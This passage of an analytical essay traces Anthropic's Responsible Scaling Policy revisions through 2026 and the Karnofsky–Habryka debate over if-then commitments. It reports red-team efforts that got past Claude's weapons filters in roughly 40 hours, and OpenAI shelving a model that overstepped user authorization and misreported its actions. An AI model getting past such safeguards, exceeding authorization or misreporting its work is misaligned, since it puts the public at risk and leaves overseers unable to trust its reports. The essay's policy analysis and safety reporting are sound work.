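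The promise on ASL-4 lasted a little longer. Amodei had told governments at Bletchley that Anthropic would define ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025, before activating its ASL-3 protections that May, the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It said in version 2.1 of its policy that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

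Amodei's prediction therefore failed, though not completely. Version 2.1 described some abilities beyond ASL-3, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state develop weapons. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. The skeptic in the October 2023 dialogue had worried about this outcome.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 1.0 of its policy had aimed to stop most non-state attackers. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the text it replaced had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of novices getting past a model's refusals, and that a few employees able to steal the weights added little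 to the risk. The argument is sensible, but it would have been more persuasive a year earlier, before the company had to meet the standard.

Anthropic also widened the escape clause. In 2023 it had reserved the clause for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

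Suppose a rival released a model that could coach novices in making biological weapons, with weaker protections than Anthropic's. Under version 1.0, that would probably not have let Anthropic loosen its safeguards, because the exception was written for imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2 would have allowed it, so ordinary commercial competition could now release Anthropic from its safeguards.

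### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, Anthropic gave up the idea that it would keep risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It described a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint helps only if the others also hold back. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

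The company therefore separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Ability that calls for stronger safeguards | What Anthropic plans regardless of others | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
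| Helping expert teams to make new weapons with effects far beyond COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can stop state-level thieves |
| Sabotage by an AI system that a company relies on heavily | Report on the system's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
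| Automating the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and better internal attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Much of the right-hand column resembles what readers thought Anthropic had promised in 2023. For example, protection against theft by states was part of the ASL-4 standard and is now only a recommendation. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place.

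It still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
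- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the case that people argued about most in 2023, a close race with one careless competitor. In such a race, Anthropic and three rivals might be a few months apart and all about to build highly capable models, with strong safeguards at two of the rivals and almost none at the third. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would have no clear lead and not all of its rivals would be careful. Under version 2 it would have had to pause or openly invoke the escape clause. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point, from high safeguards that Anthropic might lower if others were lax to modest ones that it will raise if others are strict or if it is well ahead.

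Anthropic promised two kinds of document in place of the pause. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its public models and some internal ones, and explains why the company decided to continue. If the explanation depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments," but will publicly grade its own progress on them.

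Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. This is more than Anthropic offered in 2023, but it falls short of an audit.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require a pause. In version 3.2, later that month, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This gave more power to a body that is part of Anthropic's governance but somewhat independent of its managers.

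Anthropic repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 of its policy set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, a model would reach the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

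Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as double the previous rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9 times, so doubling the rate would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Progress must also be at least double the company's fastest extended pace before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is not met if AI tools make research much faster but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress holds steady.

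The company explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted has been hard to define. Its clarifications are reasonable responses to a difficult measurement problem, but they also show how much a threshold's meaning can depend on later decisions by the company that has to obey it. Version 3.3 had similarly changed the threshold for new biological weapons. It raised the ability required, from significantly helping an expert team to standing in for a world-leading specialist, but lowered the harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it.

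### What Karnofsky thinks worked, and what did not

Karnofsky led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had pushed for it since February 2025 and was excited about the result. He judged the old policy mainly by whether it made Anthropic do safety work it would otherwise have neglected.

Karnofsky's best example is protection against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make it hard to use jailbreaks for weapons. Researchers developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. The company then had to build these into its products, keep them fast, handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers could have exemptions and get business partners to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes busy people across many departments cooperated because the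 goal was public and had the leadership's support. He is confident the policy caused this, but unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka questioned how much these protections help. In a comment on the post, he guessed that someone determined could get a particular dangerous answer out of any model in about ten hours, which is trivial compared with the work of building a weapon. Other commenters pointed out that his main example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had left outside the scope of the protections. A member of the team behind the example agreed, but said they had later got past the biological filters too, with around 40 hours of work, and had reported the flaw, which was then patched. Finding one trick that works on every question is much harder, and by Habryka's account it took the UK's AI Security Institute many months. The filters therefore seem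 to be a real obstacle, though perhaps not to a patient and well-funded attacker.

Karnofsky calls the effect of Anthropic's policy on its security mixed. The policy led the company to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes very large files such as model weights harder to steal. He worries that this drew attention away from the many dull improvements that protect a company against ordinary threats. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the data limits.

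Karnofsky is most critical of the preparation for ASL-4. Staff generally understood this level to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. He saw no way to build it in time without a pause that might last for years, or something with a similar effect. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that no model would reach ASL-4 in the meantime. Declaring that a model had reached ASL-4 would have had severe consequences. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," though he does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

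A commenter predicted this pressure in October 2023, and Karnofsky, who was at the company, says it was real. He led the rewrite of the policy, so he has a reason to make the old version sound unworkable, but this part of his account is also awkward for his employer.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, which described a model able to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. It also removed the requirement to write a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The timing looks bad, but the rewrite had been under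 way for about a year, and Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

Karnofsky concluded that implied promises to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea. He had once expected evidence of danger to be clear enough to persuade governments. Instead he found a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but also cannot show that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that its model would help novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone in those circumstances would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

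If he is right about the grey zone, the problem extends beyond Anthropic, because every if-then commitment depends on someone being able to tell when its condition has been met.

### Whether the promise had ever been binding

Habryka objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's employees had told people about the old one. By his account, they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He had doubted for years that Anthropic could defend against state-backed hackers, and staff told him it would either manage this or pause. He called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise," even though the text had always allowed revisions. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent.

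As evidence, he quoted Hubinger's 2023 defense of the pause commitment. Hubinger replied that he had been answering someone who claimed the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He wrote that the text did make that clear, and that whether the company might later change it was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

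Habryka has the stronger argument, because someone who asks whether a company will really pause wants to know what it will do, and that depends partly on its freedom to rewrite the rule. Hubinger described the document correctly, but his readers could easily have taken his description as a forecast. The evidence is public comments and Habryka's recollection of private conversations, so it cannot show how many of Anthropic's staff talked this way. Williams and Freund independently reached a similar view, writing that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

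Habryka also described harm outside the company, recalling conversations in which people in AI safety assumed that protecting weights from China must be feasible because Anthropic had committed to it, and planned accordingly. A commenter who followed security funding and policy had never heard anyone cite the RSP for this, and thought the idea came mostly from a RAND report. The effect may have been limited to people without a security background, but among them it is a small example of the legitimation that critics feared, because a company's promise made a hard problem look manageable.

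Hubinger also conceded that people should now give less weight to the case for RSPs, because it had always depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he called "extremely unlikely to happen." SB 53 had already taken effect, so he presumably meant rules strong enough to stop a company. Another commenter, who had earlier disagreed with Habryka, wrote that Habryka's view of RSPs had aged better. Habryka went further and called the whole effort on conditional commitments a waste of resources, but Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak work at least partly contradicts that claim.

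Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later warmed to it. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps led governments to intervene, but a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies release anyway would not. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any new reporting, and noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework."

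But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that it revise the promise openly. They also thought that if one company cannot solve the problem alone, as Anthropic argued, it should campaign harder for strong regulation.

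Karnofsky acknowledged that the rewrite could lead legislators to dismiss companies' safety recommendations as empty talk, since the companies do not follow them, or to conclude that safety cannot be left to the companies. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. The 2023 policy may have made self-regulation look sufficient, but Anthropic, the leading practitioner of self-regulation, admitted in the 2026 version that it is not. The White House still chose a voluntary accord seven months later.

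### Two models held back in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

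This was a costly decision about a finished product, and it is evidence against the view that companies will never act on bad test results. The cost was limited, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the decision. The framework ties safeguards mostly to what a model can do, such as assisting with cyberattacks, while Jain described what this model tended to do. In Hubinger's terms, the model failed a safety evaluation, a kind of test he thought early RSPs would have to leave for later. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral." He credited OpenAI for it and for earlier pauses in development over similar concerns, but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether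 the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

Anthropic's delay came two months later. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

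Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may have slowed the technology as a whole much less than it slowed Anthropic, because it did not apply to other companies.

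Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require the delay. It requires Anthropic to wait when it is clearly ahead, but the race Amodei described was too close for that to apply. It also requires Anthropic to match careful competitors, but only if all of them can make a strong safety case, and Amodei did not say that they could. The closest it comes to requiring a delay is a sentence in which Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on the basis of an RSP. Nine months later his own company, Anthropic, did slow down, substantially by its chief executive's account, but not on the basis of its RSP.

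Amodei's reasoning nevertheless has the form of an if-then commitment: the next generation of models needs better safeguards, and Anthropic does not have them yet, so it waits. But Anthropic set this condition shortly before acting on it, so nobody outside could have held the company to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had raised this problem in early September, after earlier slowdowns, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing," and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Amodei also set the delay to end in January, whereas an RSP of the kind that METR described in 2023 would have made it last until the safeguards were in place.

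## Would safety advocates have won stronger rules by withholding their support?

Nobody can know, but withholding praise alone would probably have changed few of the decisions that weakened AI rules after 2023. Moving people and money from work on company policies to lobbying might have done more. Karnofsky and Oliver Habryka argued about this in early 2026, in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Both accepted that some of the original hopes for RSPs had not been met, but disagreed about whether anything else would have worked better.

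### Habryka's alternative

According to Habryka, the AI safety community faced a choice about three years earlier. Some, including him, wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for rules that would slow it immediately, mainly by limiting the computing power used for training. Others thought officials and company staff were not yet convinced of the danger, so they asked only for agreement in advance on what to do if a model proved dangerous.

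Habryka thought most of the field's resources had gone into the second plan. Some people joined organizations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to supply the "ifs." Others went to work in companies and governments to write the "thens." He thought the plan had failed because nobody had found a way to connect a capability test to a law, and that the few who had tried anything like a conditional commitment regretted it. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote, and he urged people to campaign for measures that would take effect immediately.

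He overstated this when he wrote that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments, since the Seoul commitments and the EU code both contain such conditions. He was closer to right about American law. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a company to stop because of a test result.

His alternative was not a global pause in 2023, which he had never thought feasible. He had in mind measures such as these:

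- legal liability for harm caused by AI, which would work like a tax on development and weigh more heavily on more capable systems
- moratoriums on building data centers
- taxes or import tariffs on AI chips
- extensive audits
- partial nationalization

He also mentioned licensing, though he guessed it would backfire. He would judge any of these by how much it slowed the growth of AI's abilities now and how well it prepared governments to slow that growth further.

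Habryka also thought policy staff should have spent 2024 and 2025 telling policymakers directly that AI might cause human extinction. In his experience, almost every policymaker who thought seriously about the subject concluded that preventing superintelligence was the top priority. His experience is weak evidence about other policymakers, because those willing to spend hours on the subject were probably already inclined to worry.

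As evidence of political interest, Habryka cited SB 1047's liability provisions and calls by Senator Bernie Sanders and others for a moratorium on data centers. He said he had heard members of Congress who worried about AI propose direct measures more often than conditional ones. But legislators risk little by proposing a measure, and he acknowledged that many calls for a moratorium rested on environmental arguments he considered confused. SB 1047 also only partly supports his case. He said it did not depend on capability tests, but the safety protocol it required had to cover them.

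### How much effort went into RSPs

Habryka's argument depends partly on how many people and how much money the RSP plan diverted. His estimates changed during the discussion.

Habryka first wrote that "most" of the field's resources had gone into conditional commitments and the testing behind them. When a commenter objected that much work had aimed at understanding or reducing misalignment, he revised his estimate to about 60 percent of talent and funding. He then told Karnofsky that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic, and that most safety work there had revolved around the RSP in 2024 and 2025. Karnofsky, who had worked on the policy there, replied that this did not sound "remotely right." He wrote that the RSP had given a lot of safety work an organizing framework, but that people would have had reasons to do that work anyway. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the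 share and guessed that the RSP was responsible for 15 to 20 percent of the safety work at Anthropic.

The revision makes a large difference to the total. If half the field works at Anthropic and RSPs account for 15 to 20 percent of Anthropic's work, the company contributes only 7.5 to 10 percentage points of the field's effort. To reach 60 percent overall, practically everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on conditional commitments. But Habryka seems to have left AI companies out of the 60 percent figure. In that case, 30 points would come from outside Anthropic and 7.5 to 10 from inside, for a total of a little under 40 percent. That would still be a large share of a small field, though all of these figures are guesses.

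Beth Barnes, who founded METR, objected to the claim about talent. She thought that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined, and said she tracked this because she did not want to take people from other good work. Another commenter listed more than a dozen staff who had been involved in AI safety for years. Barnes replied that several of them had come straight from university, an unfinished doctorate or non-technical work. She also named more than two dozen experienced technical researchers at Anthropic, and a third commenter agreed that Anthropic had taken far more talent from the field than METR had.

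Habryka agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. But he thought technical safety research was one of the less valuable uses of an extra person, and that the field needed generalists and communicators more. Barnes's count therefore addresses only part of his complaint, because someone who had never held a research job might still have made a good lobbyist.

The two sides also disagreed about why people went into evaluations work. Karnofsky wrote that the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments and had other benefits. Habryka agreed that it came first but recalled that RSPs had been central to the case for joining METR or Apollo, and for the grants to them that he assessed. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on the field's strategy in 2024, partly supports both of them. It lists investing heavily in Anthropic, partly as a place to pioneer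 voluntary commitments, among that year's main approaches, and describes evaluations both as a way to build political will and as a necessary condition for those commitments.

RSPs may not be the main reason the field had so few lobbyists. One advocate who had worked on model AI legislation estimated in 2025 that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. The advocate blamed the imbalance on a habit of waiting for more research, more experience and more senior recruits before asking for laws. Without RSPs, people with that habit might have written more papers rather than lobbied.

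### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky agreed that political will for slowing AI was much weaker than he had hoped, and that this made some of the founding hopes for RSPs look untenable. But he thought the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He wrote that if-then commitments were not going to produce a pause in the current climate, but that advocacy for pausing had never had a promising path to one either. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. Legislators had used computing power only to decide which companies had to report, roughly as SB 53 does.

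Karnofsky also thought Habryka was comparing one narrow project with a broad category of advocacy, and proposed two fairer comparisons. One would compare campaigns for an explicit slowdown with campaigns for RSPs and laws based on them. The other would compare the general case for direct regulation with the general case for testing models, adding safeguards and being open about both. He thought the RSP side had achieved more in both, because SB 53 and the EU code had significant RSP-like elements and companies had changed their behavior.

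By 2026, Karnofsky believed the global pause he had favored in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point where Anthropic's original RSP implied stopping. He thought the earlier pause would have prevented a lot of useful alignment research and given the world less chance to learn about AI, while barely reducing catastrophic risk.

Habryka mostly agreed about timing. He thought a short pause in the past few years would have been useful only because it would have made later pauses more likely, and that the ideal time to stop was when AI reached roughly the abilities he expected it to have in early 2027. They differed over whether demanding strong measures early makes them easier to get later.

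A footnote in Karnofsky's post helps his critics on this point. He wrote that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak," to explain why he had expected more progress by 2026. But if political interest rarely peaks, what advocates ask for at the peak matters more, which was Akash Wasil's objection at the time.

Critics also objected that Karnofsky treated political will as something outside companies' control. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, wrote that frontier developers have a responsibility to create it, and that Amodei had done the opposite by publicly disparaging the idea of a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that if a company drops a plan because nobody wants strong regulation, it should have been calling loudly for that regulation. He saw little of this from Anthropic's leaders.

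Another commenter answered that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political action committees that favor it, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and tried third-party reviews of its safety case. A critic replied that none of this would force Anthropic to make a costly decision. Both can be accurate, because a company can want more regulation than its rivals do and still avoid asking for rules that would stop it.

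### Why the two men read the same laws differently

Habryka and Karnofsky applied different tests of success. Habryka saw no movement on if-then commitments in state or federal law, while Karnofsky saw SB 53 as partly RSP-like. Each also counted European rules as support for his own side.

| Measure | By Habryka's test: does it slow AI now, or make slowing it easier? | By Karnofsky's test: does it make testing, safeguards or openness more common? |
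|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's liability provisions | The closest advocates came to success | A partial fit, since the bill also required a safety protocol, but it never became law |
| SB 53 | No, because companies choose their own conditions and need not include a pause | Yes, because large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| EU AI Act and its code | Yes, because it puts requirements on every frontier developer as soon as it takes effect | Yes, because the code asks for a framework much like an RSP |
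| Proposed moratoriums on data centers | Yes, and a sign of political interest | No, because they concern construction and not how companies manage risk |

If a law made every developer test its models and publish the results, at a cost of 1 percent of its budget and with no delay, Karnofsky would call it progress, but Habryka would think it achieved little. If another law taxed chips heavily enough to slow training by a tenth but didn't require safety tests, they would probably switch verdicts.

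This disagreement stems from different views of the danger. Karnofsky wrote that he wants to reduce risk at the margin and does not believe that disaster is nearly certain without dramatically better safety. Habryka wants regulation to slow AI step by step until it amounts to a pause. Karnofsky acknowledged that someone with certain views of the risk might reasonably consider all the progress on testing and transparency worthless.

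The difference also affects how much withholding support would have had to achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that backing RSPs gave a 60 percent chance of a modest law like SB 53 and a 5 percent chance of a strict one, and that withholding support would have cut the chance of the modest law to 30 percent. How far withholding support would have had to raise the chance of a strict law to be the better choice then depends on the value of the modest law.

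| Value of a strict law | Chance of a strict law at which withholding support breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5 times a modest law | 11 percent |
| 20 times a modest law | 6.5 percent |
| The modest law is worth nothing | 5 percent, so any increase is a gain |

In the first row, withholding support would have had to more than double the chance of a strict law to be the better choice. Someone who thinks modest laws do nothing needs hardly any evidence that withholding would have worked to favor it. Much of the disagreement about the lost opportunity is therefore about how much laws like SB 53 accomplish, and better information about the politics of 2023 would not settle it.

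### Supporters who changed their minds

Several people who had worked on RSPs or defended them said in 2026 that the plan had disappointed them. The commenter who conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had aged better appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, Habryka's partner in the October 2023 dialogue, because the comment compares both writers' positions in an earlier post. He promised to write more about how he had been wrong, but said he still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's argument. He did not say that a campaign for direct regulation would have succeeded.

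Hubinger no longer expected governments to turn company policies into hard regulation, and described version 3 of Anthropic's policy as relying on transparency instead. Barnes wrote that METR might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past, but she thought its broad aim was still to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. She hoped METR could help make the response better informed if political will rose later.

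Anthropic employees mostly blamed the political climate. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like," in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. His colleague Drake Thomas regretted the way that he and others had talked about the commitments in 2023 and 2024. He gave three reasons why the policies had not become if-then regulation:

- Political will had changed.
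- Other companies had adopted the idea only in part.
- Precise thresholds had proved very hard to write years in advance.

Thomas saw the last of these as partly a success, because companies had discovered the problem before governments wrote rigid thresholds into law and provoked a backlash. Voluntary trials do have this advantage, but it does not help his case much if the trial delayed legislation past the best time to pass it.

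Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, made that charge directly, writing that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to undermine critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Thomas accepted that RSPs had played some role in recruitment. He answered that the company had intended the policies to make if-then laws more likely, and asked how its talk of firm commitments had made such laws less likely.

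Critics have the least evidence for the claim that withholding support would have won stronger rules. The supporters' regrets show that RSPs achieved less than their designers hoped, but every alternative might have achieved even less. A person who had campaigned for a conditional treaty told Habryka that there seemed to be no appetite for a pause, conditional or unconditional. But they still thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to public awareness and lobbying, because a lack of better tests was not what held regulation back.

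### Decisions that withheld support might have changed

Withholding support could mean staying silent, opposing the policies in public, or lobbying for legislation instead. Silence would have been the least effective, because the companies did not need outside permission to publish policies. Officials at Bletchley would have heard about Anthropic's RSP from Amodei even if Christiano, Karnofsky and METR had refused to help.

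In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Habryka said that he could withhold his own endorsement, but that he expected influence to shift toward people who gave theirs. Officials who want expert approval can usually find an expert who will give it, so refusing would have worked only if most of the field had joined in.

The decisions that did most to weaken or delay binding rules also had causes that advocates' praise did not control.

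| Decision | Main reasons | What withheld support might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain decides in February 2024 to legislate only if it loses confidence in voluntary measures | Worry about innovation, and uncertainty about what to write into law | More than in any other case, since public doubts from respected experts would have borne directly on the government's test |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in September 2024 | His objections to the bill's scope, after opposition from companies and members of Congress | Probably little, and perhaps for the worse |
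| Trump revokes Biden's executive order in January 2025 | An election, and hostility to regulation | Nothing |
| Britain delays its AI bill in 2025 | Reportedly, a wish to align with the Trump administration | Almost nothing |
| Hochul negotiates a ban on releasing dangerous models out of New York's law in 2025 | Industry pressure, with California's law available as a substitute | Possibly something, though she might have vetoed the bill instead |

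Britain is the critics' strongest example. If the best-known people in AI safety had jointly said that company policies deserved no confidence, ministers would have found it harder to defend waiting to regulate. But the gain might not have lasted, since the next government also delayed, apparently for reasons unrelated to RSPs.

In California, withholding support could have made stronger rules harder to pass. If advocates had persuaded companies to promise nothing, or had dismissed their promises as meaningless, Senator Scott Wiener would have lost his argument that SB 1047 only required companies to keep those promises. The legislature passed the bill a year after advocates praised RSPs, so their praise did not stop a majority from voting for stronger rules.

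Advocates would more plausibly have won stronger rules by moving effort into lobbying than by withholding support. In both California and New York, only the governor stood in the way of a stronger law. A few dozen more people lobbying those two governors, or organizing voters and donors, might have helped more than another critical essay about Anthropic's policy. But companies could have spent more in response, and SB 1047 failed even with the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm as a co-sponsor. Nobody has shown how many more lobbyists advocates would have needed.

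In September 2026, most safety advocates withheld praise from the White House Accord, with no visible effect on Trump. This is a poor test of what would have happened in 2023, because Trump was hostile to warnings about AI safety, whereas Sunak had taken them seriously. Still, it suggests that advocates' approval mattered only to governments that already wanted it. Events may influence policy more than endorsements do, since the Senate talks on blocking unsafe models took place in the same month as the alarming disclosures about AI agents.
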